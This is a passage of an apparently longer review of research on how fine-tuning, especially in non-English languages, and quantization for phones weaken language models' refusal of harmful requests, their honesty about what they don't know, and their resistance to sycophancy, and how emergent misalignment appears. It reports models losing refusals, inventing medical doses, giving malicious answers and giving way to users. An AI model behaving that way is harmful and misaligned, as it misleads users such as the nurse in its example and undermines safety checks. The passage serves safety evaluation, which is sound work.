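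These explanations can all be true at once. A few sensitive directions might control the opening words, and a small shift along them might leave most of what the model has learned about harm in place. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another possible explanation, "elasticity", which is a model's tendency to revert towards its pretrained state because pretraining used so much more data.

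Another theory is that a few unusual harmless examples weaken refusal because their effect on the weights happens to oppose safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training. In one version of Llama, the rate of harmful answers was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples, which is an improvement but still far too high.

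### Why a new language might be especially risky

The content of the training examples seems to matter more than the act of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a one-billion-parameter Llama model generate its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Its compliance with harmful requests rose far less than when they used the datasets' original answers, and compliance fell slightly after one pass through the model's own Dolly answers. The software, the LoRA method and the number of examples were the same, so none of them can be the main cause.

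This is discouraging for local-language work, where the whole purpose is to train the model on text unlike what it would have written. The type of task may matter too. *Multitask-Bench* (Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues, 2025) compared several, including summarising and classification, and found that training for translation and for writing code weakened safeguards most. Translation is a common reason to fine-tune a model on another language.

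LoRA offers some protection, but less as the number of training examples grows. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100 examples, its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 44.8%, compared with only 9.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. A local-language project is likely to use thousands of examples.

Guo's and Fraser's teams both worked only in English, so their results can't show what happens when the training language changes.

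### The same thousand examples in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, patterned on Dolly, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Since the content stayed the same, differences in the results should mostly reflect the language and the quality of the translation.

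They used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models: Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion), and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). They trained each model in each of nine languages with three random seeds, which fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. For each seed, they trained once for one pass through the data and once for three, producing 324 fine-tuned models. They evaluated 357 models in total, including the six originals and 27 more for testing other settings.

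The 440 harmful requests came from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and covered 44 topics. Each fine-tuned model received them in English and in the language it was fine-tuned in. Native speakers checked the translated requests and rewrote any that had lost their meaning. A program translated the answers into English, and a 7-billion-parameter model built for this benchmark labeled each one as compliant or not.

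The table gives compliance rates, in per cent, for the three smallest models after one pass of fine-tuning. "Own language" means the language used for fine-tuning. The LoRA multiplier α/r was 2 in the gentler setting and 8 in the stronger one, which the team used for its main results.

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English: before | English: gentler | English: stronger | Own language: before | Own language: gentler | Own language: stronger |
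|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
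| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Gemma 3 1B changed most. It carried out about 133 of the 440 harmful English requests before fine-tuning, and about 338 after fine-tuning on a thousand harmless Hindi examples. The Hindi examples can't have taught it to understand English requests, and its willingness to answer harmless ones barely changed, so the increase looks like a loss of refusal. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* that fine-tuning on harmful examples in one language can also weaken refusal in others.

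However, most of Gemma's loss of refusal had little to do with Hindi. After training on the English originals, the model complied with about 288 requests, and Hindi accounts for roughly 50 more. With the gentler setting, the difference shrank to about three requests, with compliance at 44.8% after Hindi and 44.1% after English.

The gentler setting didn't help in Hindi, where compliance rose from 16.6% to 43.3%, slightly above the 42.0% with the stronger setting. Some of this rise could come from better comprehension, because the model complied less in Hindi than in English before fine-tuning and the team didn't count confused answers separately. Someone adapting the model couldn't tell how much from the final rate alone.

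### When the English test misses the damage

Testing Gemma 3 4B only in English would have missed an increase in its compliance with harmful requests. Its compliance with harmful requests in English was almost unchanged after fine-tuning in English and generally fell after fine-tuning in other languages. But after Portuguese fine-tuning, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Portuguese has plenty of training text, so it seems unlikely that the original model failed to understand most of these requests.

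Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B in any of the nine languages made it more compliant in English, but it became more compliant in the training language only when that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. Someone who tested the Danish-tuned model only in Danish would have missed the change in English.

Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest of the six models, moved in the opposite direction from Gemma 3 1B. After Hindi fine-tuning, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 83.2% to 36.5% in English and from 42.3% to 4.8% in Hindi. It also became less likely to carry out harmless requests, so the team suspects that training damaged the model generally. A model that can no longer give useful answers scores well on a test that counts harmful help. When Hawkins and colleagues trained for five passes through the data, compliance often dropped to zero across the models they tested, probably for the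 same reason.

In a follow-up test, the larger Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, also complied less after English or Hindi fine-tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B complied more in English. Whether compliance rises or falls may depend on the model family as much as on model size.

Hawkins and colleagues report that fine-tuning in another language usually has a larger effect than fine-tuning in English. When models were tested in the language they were trained in, compliance rose more than in the English baseline in two-thirds of comparisons. However, they measured these rises as ratios, and most languages started from a lower rate than English. For Gemma 3 1B, compliance rose more in Hindi than in English as a ratio (2.5 times versus 2.2 times), but less in percentage points (25 versus 35).

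In the one-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the training language rose relatively less for low-resource languages than for languages with more online text. One possible explanation is that the models were too weak in the low-resource languages to comply with much. Uneven translation quality makes the languages harder to compare. Reviewers found 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, but no more than 2% in any other language. The study also included no African language, so someone adapting a model to Hausa or Chichewa can treat its results as a warning but not as an estimate of how much compliance will rise.

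### How far the safety contrast moves

To see what fine-tuning had changed inside the models, Hawkins and colleagues used nearly the same calculation that gives the refusal direction. They subtracted the average activations for 44 harmless English prompts from those for 44 harmful ones, before and after fine-tuning. The drift is the change in this contrast, v:

Δv = v after fine-tuning − v before fine-tuning

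If v had only two numbers and changed from (3, 1) to (2, 3), the drift would be (−1, 2) and its length would be √5, or about 2.2. Real activations contain far more numbers, so the team reduced each drift to the two dimensions in which the fine-tuned models varied most and measured its length there. They did this four-fifths of the way through each model, where fine-tuning had consistently changed the activations.

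English fine-tuning caused the largest drift in five of the six models but often changed compliance the least, so a larger drift did not reliably mean a greater loss of refusal. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, refusal rose with small drifts and returned to its original rate with large ones. In both Llama models, compliance rose most with small drifts. Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B showed no consistent pattern.

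The team suggests that a small shift leaves a model in an uncertain state, which some model families resolve by refusing and others by complying. This describes the results more than it explains them. The size of the drift also doesn't show its direction, so a model could move a long way without getting any closer to compliance. The prompts were in English, which may partly explain why English training moved these activations most. Someone adapting a model can't use the size of the drift to judge how safe it is.

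Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B in English changed its English compliance less than fine-tuning in Hindi or Portuguese did, but still more than doubled it.

### Harm that rises and then falls

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a study from Canada's National Research Council, complicates the picture of steady damage. The researchers object that most experiments stop training at an arbitrary point, whereas people adapting a model for real use stop when it does its new job well. They therefore used LoRA to fine-tune two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each model after each of five passes through the training data. Most of the training tasks, such as school mathematics and science questions, had answers that could be checked.

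The safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a separate model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated the answers. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common again. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were roughly as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3 4B, which began with 27% harmful answers, was usually safer. Only Llama 3.2 1B ended up less safe on average.

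Task accuracy was also usually highest at the end of training, so someone adapting a model who picks the most accurate version would often avoid the worst of the damage. The team doesn't know why safety recovers. Hawkins's main results come from models trained for a single pass, when the effects were strongest, so they may overstate the damage in a model released after longer training. But in most cases the Hawkins models complied with about as many English requests after three passes as after one, so recovery isn't reliable.

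Fraser and colleagues, whose team shares several members with the Canadian team, had earlier found no recovery. In their four combinations of model and dataset, harm stayed at its raised level or kept growing over five passes. Much of this disagreement may come from the choice of judge. Fraser's team used the SORRY-Bench judge, which checks whether an answer helps with the request. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both this judge and Llama Guard to Llama 3.2 1B, compliance tended to rise over the five passes while the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe fell.

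An answer can comply without being harmful. In one of Fraser's examples, a user asks a fine-tuned Llama for insults to use on a relative at dinner, and the model replies with a bland remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted that as compliance, although a toxicity detector scored it only 0.04 out of 1.

### Judges that misread broken answers

Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions sometimes made the Canadian team's models answer everything with a single letter or word. One such model, trained on true-or-false questions, replied "FALSE" to a request for help hiding evidence of a killing, and Llama Guard rated the reply unsafe. After training on science quizzes, the rate of harmful answers appeared to rise from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B, but many of the answers were too incoherent to harm anyone.

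Llama Guard wrongly flagged incoherent answers as harmful, whereas Qwen3 0.6B probably only seemed to improve in the Hawkins study because its answers were poor and the judge found little useful help in them. Neither score is a good measure of refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside any safety test, which is especially important when a small model is fine-tuned in a language it handles badly.

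The choice of test questions can also reverse a conclusion. After five training passes through mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another benchmark of plainly malicious requests.

### Which results survive the noise

These figures can vary considerably by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on Dolly complied with 73% of the SORRY-Bench requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Results also varied when they repeated the test on the same trained model. In response to one racist request, it produced a rebuke on one attempt and complied on another. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased average compliance for Llama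 but had no clear effect on Mistral 7B.

The multilingual results can be compared with a spread of nine points, although Hawkins and colleagues averaged over three seeds, so their figures should be somewhat steadier. Gemma 3 1B's 47-point rise in English after Hindi training is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed. We can be less sure of the extra 11 points that Hindi training added over English training, and we can conclude almost nothing from the five-point difference between Hindi and Portuguese. Llama 3.2 1B's four-point change after English training could also be noise.

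The broad effect appears across different judges and sets of questions. Harmless English data raised harm in all of Fraser's combinations, in both models tested in 2023, and in both of Guo's models when every weight was trained. The Canadian team's larger models show that the effect isn't universal, but someone adapting a model has no good reason to assume it will be unaffected. The Portuguese result for Gemma 3 4B shows that passing a safety test in English doesn't guarantee safety in the language people will use.

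The exact rates, the ranking of languages and the effect of longer training are much less settled. The local-language figures are also the hardest to measure. The Hawkins scores depend on back-translations, and native speakers who checked these found at least 91% accurate in six of the eight languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. The team argues that a rough translation usually reveals whether an answer complied. That is probably true of fluent answers, but less so of the garbled ones that weak models produce.

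## What fine-tuning does to honesty

Fine-tuning can also change how a model handles questions it can't answer. Suppose a nurse asks an offline assistant for the dose of a malaria tablet, using a brand name known only in her district. The original model replies that it doesn't recognise the brand and tells her to check the leaflet. Someone then fine-tunes the model on several thousand questions about medicines whose answers all give a dose. When the nurse asks again, the new version makes up a dose, "two tablets twice a day for three days".

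Neither version has the right dose, but they differ in honesty. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides honesty into two parts. Self-knowledge is the ability to distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't, and self-expression is telling the user when it can't. The fine-tuned assistant may have lost either one. If an unfamiliar brand name still produces different activations from a familiar one, the assistant has kept its self-knowledge and lost only self-expression, which is probably easier to repair.

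The invented dose isn't deliberate deception either. To deceive deliberately, the model would have to represent the right dose internally and give a wrong one to achieve some goal. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) distinguishes such strategic deception from "synthetic dishonesty", in which training has simply made wrong answers more probable.

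### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Researchers call a fluent answer with made-up content a hallucination. By 2023, several suspected that fine-tuning on new facts could cause hallucinations by training a model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short English questions about facts such as where a place is.

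The researchers first tested which facts the model already had. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Results were best after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts had done almost no harm. The harm came with longer training, and the team summarised it as:

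accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Accuracy is the percentage of new questions the model answers correctly. K is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%.

The lost answers included facts that the model had known well. When the team trained it on unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6% of the best-known questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. The damage also spread to types of question that weren't in the training data. This is strictly a loss of accuracy rather than honesty, but the model answered every question, so each lost answer became a false statement with no warning. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced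 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), may explain the spread. It reports that after a model learned new facts, the names that answered them became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Local-language data probably contains many facts the model doesn't know, such as the names of district clinics and crop varieties. A fact that a model can produce in English but not in Chichewa may also behave like an unknown one, though an English experiment on one model can't show that. But few people train an adapter for 50 passes. The Chichewa project made four passes through its text, and training that stops that early may never reach the harmful stage unless the data repeats the same facts many times.

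Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were unknown. Out of 100 test questions, the ordinary fine-tuned model answered 43 correctly and 57 wrongly. The relabelled version answered about 36 correctly and 22 wrongly, and declined the rest. A nurse using the relabelled version would get about seven fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones, which seems a good trade.

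### Weighting examples by what the model knows

Knowledge comes in degrees, and a method from April 2026 takes account of this. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers at Naver Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each training question five times. The knowledge score, s, is the share of attempts that a larger model judged correct. It sets how strongly the example counts in training:

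weight = (5s + 1) ÷ 6

An example that the model got right in all five attempts has a weight of 1. With two correct attempts the weight is 0.5, and with none it is one-sixth. When every attempt failed, the team also put a marker meaning "I don't know" after the correct answer. The model learns to add this marker to its own doubtful answers.

The small model Llama 3.2 3B has little medical knowledge. It failed all five attempts on 67% of questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 14% of those from SciQ, an easier set of science questions.

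With weighting, the model used the marker much more selectively. It marked 21.6% of its *correct* MedQA answers, compared with 75.3% under R-Tuning, an earlier method that only divides examples into known and unknown. Of all the answers the weighted model marked, 91.2% were wrong.

That last figure sounds better than it is, because 81.5% of all the model's MedQA answers were wrong. The published rates imply that out of 100 medical questions, the model marked about 45 answers, 41 of them wrong, and left another 40 wrong answers unmarked. Only about a quarter of the unmarked answers were right, compared with about two-thirds on SciQ. So a marker like this could be useful in a school science app, but a nurse couldn't trust an answer just because it was unmarked.

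Accuracy on MedQA was slightly lower, at 18.5% compared with 20.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Using the method in Hausa would require a judge that can grade Hausa answers and an app that displays the marker, since software can easily hide it.

### When every training example has an answer

Fine-tuning may suppress "I don't know" even if the data contains no new facts. As with refusal, the training objective doesn't reward declining if every example gives an answer. Kang and colleagues (2024), cited by Gekhman and colleagues, found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way their training examples did, so a model whose examples answered unfamiliar dosing questions with a dose will also give one.

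To find out what this kind of training damages, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, both with LoRA and by training all the weights, on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts. The fine-tuned model was much less honest when tested on FalseQA, where the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise. HotpotQA must have contained some facts that were new to the model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training on new facts from the effect of training the model to always answer.

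To find out whether self-knowledge had survived fine-tuning, the team used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's activations at one layer. Here they predicted whether a question was answerable. Probes worked well at every layer of the fine-tuned model, and so did probes trained on the original model's activations and applied to the fine-tuned one without adjustment. This suggests that fine-tuning barely changed the pattern that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

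The team then trained the damaged model on examples that included "I don't know" answers, and its honesty recovered sharply after only 60 training steps. They conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's self-expression but left its self-knowledge largely intact. The evidence on refusal is similar, since a few safety examples were enough to restore it.

Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on incorrect ones, and trained probes that could tell the versions apart almost perfectly. When Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the probes' performance dropped almost to chance. Shi's probes might likewise depend partly on the wording of false-premise questions, so their results aren't conclusive. The rebound isn't conclusive either, because 60 steps might be enough to teach the behaviour from scratch.

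Still, other work also finds a gap between what a model registers and what it says, and in smaller models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment before a model produces the first word of its reply. They compared the scores of possible first words:

margin = score of the best word for starting an answer − score of the best word for declining

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In a test of ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on English questions, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models therefore carried some information about what they could answer, but the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

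Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Some components in the earlier layers push the model towards answering. Others push it towards declining, but they act later and are often too weak to overcome the earlier effect. Gemma 3 4B did worst, leaning towards answering 41% of unanswerable questions. Anyone who fine-tunes its chat version therefore starts with a model that already answers many questions it should decline.

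### How to score honesty

A model that says "I don't know" to everything never makes anything up, so counting those replies isn't enough. Shi and colleagues use two scores. The F1 score treats declining as a way of detecting unanswerable questions:

F1 = 2D ÷ (2D + W + M)

D is the number of unanswerable questions that the model declines, W is the number of answerable questions that it wrongly declines, and M is the number of unanswerable questions that it answers. The refusal difference is the percentage of unanswerable questions that the model declines minus the percentage of answerable questions that it declines.

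Here are three imaginary models, each with 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | F1 (%) | Refusal difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers nearly everything | 20 | 2 | 32.8 | 18 |
| Fairly careful | 60 | 10 | 70.6 | 50 |
| Declines everything | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 0 |

By F1 alone, the useless third model looks nearly as good as the second. Shi's results include a similar case. When the team mixed a small number of "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training data, the resulting model had an F1 of 67.1% on FalseQA but a refusal difference of 2.3 points, so it was apparently declining almost everything. The model trained without those examples had a lower F1, 56.5%, but a difference of 23.3 points.

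### Restoring some of the original weights

If the damage is to self-expression, it may be possible to repair it without retraining the whole model. Shi and colleagues do this by restoring some of the weights to their original values. In their method, a neuron is one row of a weight matrix.

1. They measure how sensitive the model's errors are to each neuron, once on 128 honesty examples and once on 128 examples of the new task. Call these scores h and t.
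2. They rank the neurons by h × log(h ÷ t) and keep the top half in each matrix. A neuron with h = 4 and t = 1 scores about 5.5, while one with h = 4 and t = 4 scores zero because the new task needs it just as much.
3. They select the 40% of matrices in which fine-tuning moved these neurons furthest.
4. They put the selected neurons back to their values before fine-tuning. This changes about 20% of the weights.
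5. They add a correction, because the restored neurons now have to work with others that fine-tuning has changed.

The repair took under four minutes on a data-centre graphics card. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 over five honesty tests from 52.0% to 72.8%, and its average refusal difference from 31.1 to 42.6 points. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed. The gains were similar but somewhat smaller for a version fine-tuned on medical exam questions. But on FalseQA the refusal difference fell from 23.3 to 17.6 points, so the repaired model was slightly worse at telling that test's questions apart.

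Shi and colleagues report that the method recovers 33.25% of the honesty lost in fine-tuning, which would leave two-thirds of the damage in place. This is hard to check because their main results table has no scores for the original model. The method raises the damaged model's F1 score by 40% after HotpotQA training and by 28% after medical training, so 33.25% may be an average of gains like these over the damaged model, rather than the share of lost honesty recovered.

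It is also unclear how much the choice of neurons matters. When the team chose neurons at random but kept the correction, average F1 after fine-tuning on HotpotQA still rose to 65.4%, about two-thirds of the gain from the full method. Careful selection without the correction did about equally well. People adapting a model can use the method because it requires only the original weights and a few hundred examples. Writing good "I don't know" examples in the local language may be harder.

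### When bad examples change other behaviour

Training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can change how it behaves in others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in other ways, including with reinforcement learning. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the solution in which it misbehaves generally is more stable and more efficient, which may be why training tends to produce it.

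Small models seem less prone to this, at least when the bad examples are code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to rule out damage that any fine-tuning might do. Only two models became misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In the smallest models, the difference between the two copies was close to zero.

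Training on deliberately reckless medical advice had a much broader effect. All 12 models gave significantly more misaligned answers afterwards, partly because the test included questions about harm and safety, which were close to what the models had just learned. But 7 of the 12 also did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both effects were stronger in larger models.

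The loss of truthfulness usually appeared late in training. When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, stopping earlier prevented it in 11 of 13 cases and barely reduced performance on the task. Early stopping also helped after medical fine-tuning, in four of the six cases where the team assessed it. TruthfulQA tests accuracy more than willingness to admit ignorance.

Misalignment learned in one language can also appear in others. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned Cohere's small Tiny Aya models on insecure-text datasets in English and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, though unevenly. The languages seemed to share a direction for misalignment in the models' activations, much like the refusal direction, and misalignment was strongest in the languages whose internal representations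 overlapped most with that direction.

Someone might adapt a model like Tiny Aya for Hausa or Yoruba. If the training set mixes English and local-language examples, bad English examples could affect answers in both languages, and a reviewer who checked only the local-language examples wouldn't find the cause.

The Tiny Aya result doesn't fit easily with the near-zero effect Schreiber and Goldstein found in small models, although the training data and tests differed. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code and could separate aligned from misaligned activations 99.6% of the time. The behaviour Syed then reduced was "code spillover", which presumably means code in answers that don't call for it. So training on insecure code may change small models in ways that a test for malicious opinions mostly misses.

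All these experiments used deliberately bad data. A local-language health project is more likely to have accidental errors, such as a dose that a translation program garbled. Unlike reckless advice, these errors don't point consistently in one direction. They could easily teach a model false facts, but it is an open question whether they also make it less honest in general.

### How far the findings carry over

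Most honesty experiments use English questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Phones often run smaller models, usually quantized, and quantization may also change honesty. The studies of knowledge weighting and of the answering margin include 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, so the basic pattern probably holds at that size. Language is the bigger gap, because none of the honesty studies described here fine-tunes a model in a low-resource language and compares its honesty before and after.

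In the study closest to this topic, *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated 313 mathematics problems into French and Greek, along with 1,102 versions that lacked essential information or contradicted themselves. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Llama models of the same size that others had adapted, Krikri for Greek and French-Alpaca for French.

When the prompt mentioned that a problem might be unsolvable, the original Llama declined unsolvable problems more often in English than in French or Greek. Each adapted model declined them most often in the language it was adapted for, but it also wrongly declined more solvable problems in that language. Adaptation therefore seems to have made the models more likely to decline, but no better at judging when they should. In Krikri, the internal signal of solvability was still clearly weaker in Greek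 than in English, despite the Greek training.

The prompt strongly affected how often a model's reply to an unsolvable problem matched a probe's reading of its activations. For Krikri in Greek, the two matched 27.3% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 55.6% when the prompt mentioned unsolvable problems. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model in the study, rose from 53.5% to 83.2% in Greek and did slightly better there than in English. This is encouraging for small models, but French and Greek both have far more digital text than Hausa. A contradictory mathematics problem also has no answer, whereas the nurse's question has one that the model does not know.

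A model may hold less information about the limits of its own knowledge in a language it handles badly. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) detects hallucinations from the activations of two 7-billion-parameter models. On one benchmark it scored about 98% in English and 96% in French. It did less well in Bangla and worst in Amharic. The team attributes the Amharic result to the models' poor recall of facts in that language. Shi's finding that knowledge boundaries remain readable after fine-tuning may therefore hold less well for Amharic.

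Hallucination seems to be more common in smaller models and in languages with less text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found higher rates in Danish and especially Icelandic than in English and German, and the highest rates in Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model tested. The size of the language gap is uncertain because the program that labels hallucinations probably produces more false positives in lower-resource languages.

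### Confidence in other languages

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. This confidence can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, even if it doesn't express confidence in words. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises earlier research that found worse calibration in low-resource languages and in languages unlike English.

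Recent measurements differ on how much more overconfident models are outside English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models in 13 languages besides English. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English and confidence only 1.8 points lower, which is a small gap. In Swahili, Arabic and Thai, confidence fell less than accuracy for all 25 models.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports much larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. In four sets of results, the gap averaged 27 to 39 points in low-resource languages and 17 to 30 points in high-resource ones. In one of the four, confidence in low-resource languages was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models were also much less accurate in low-resource languages, with at most 35% of answers right in these results. A small model in a language it barely handles is probably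 closer to this case.

People using an app usually see only the model's wording, which can be even less informative about accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 49% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B worded confidently were wrong, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. Llama's answers were about equally accurate whether worded confidently or hesitantly. In every other language tested, confidently worded answers were wrong more often than in English.

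### Flattery and giving way

A model may also abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, across 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that endorsed the user's view and one that disagreed or declined, then recorded which one had the higher probability per token under the model.

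All six models favoured the flattering reply more often in languages that are almost absent from instruction training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. In languages with moderate or limited resources, such as Hindi and Tamil, Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 12B showed almost no increase, so good coverage of a language seems to help.

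This method avoids the need to judge garbled text, but a model might choose one of two prepared replies and never write either on its own. In a language the model can barely use, its choice may also depend on surface features of the wording.

Models are not always more sycophantic in languages with fewer resources. For *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models 100 questions from each of two tests in six well-resourced languages, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "I don't think that's right." Qwen2.5 7B was most accurate in English but also gave way most often in that language. On TruthfulQA, it abandoned 64% of its correct English answers and only 10% of its correct Japanese ones.

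They also counted how often a model changed an answer that was initially wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B this was the most common outcome, at 41% to 42% of all trials. In these cases, training the model to keep its original answer would only make it repeat its mistake. Shah and colleagues didn't separate these cases from those where the model's first answer was correct, so their results can't show how often the models flattered users in Khmer or Lao despite having better information.

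## What compression for small devices does to safeguards

Developers usually have to quantize a fine-tuned model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits, so that it fits on a phone. A quantized model can write as fluently as the original and score as well on accuracy tests, yet refuse far fewer harmful requests. Whether this happens depends on the model, the number of bits, the quantization format and the language.

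### Rounding a group of weights

At 4 bits, the software rounds each weight in a small group to one of 16 levels. A simple method spaces these evenly between the lowest and highest weights in the group. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounding as:

Q(w) = s × round((w − z) ÷ s) + z

Here w is the original weight, s (the scale) is the distance between levels, and z (the zero-point) is the lowest weight in the group.

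For example, a group with the weights −0.31, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.44 spans 0.75. The 16 levels have 15 gaps between them, so s = 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05.

| Original weight | Steps above the lowest | Stored number | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| 0.15 | 9.2 | 9 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| 0.44 | 15 | 15 | 0.44 | 0 |

The file keeps the four stored numbers, the scale and the zero-point. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, which is 0.025 here. But one unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for the whole group. If the last weight were 2.69, the step would be 0.20, and both 0.02 and 0.15 would become 0.09. Using fewer bits also makes rounding coarser. At 2 bits there are only four levels, so the step in the original group grows to 0.25 and 0.02 becomes −0.06.

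The effect on the model also depends on the inputs, because a layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. If all four inputs are 1, the errors in the table partly cancel and the output is off by 0.01. If the second input is 10 instead and the others are still 1, the output is off by 0.19.

### What the common formats try to preserve

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio use the GGUF file format. GGUF models are available at compression levels with names like Q8_0, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the number is roughly the bits per weight. K marks a scheme that also compresses the scales of neighbouring groups. The final S or M, for small or medium, shows how many of the more sensitive matrices get extra bits. The main aim at each level is to keep the weights close to their original values.

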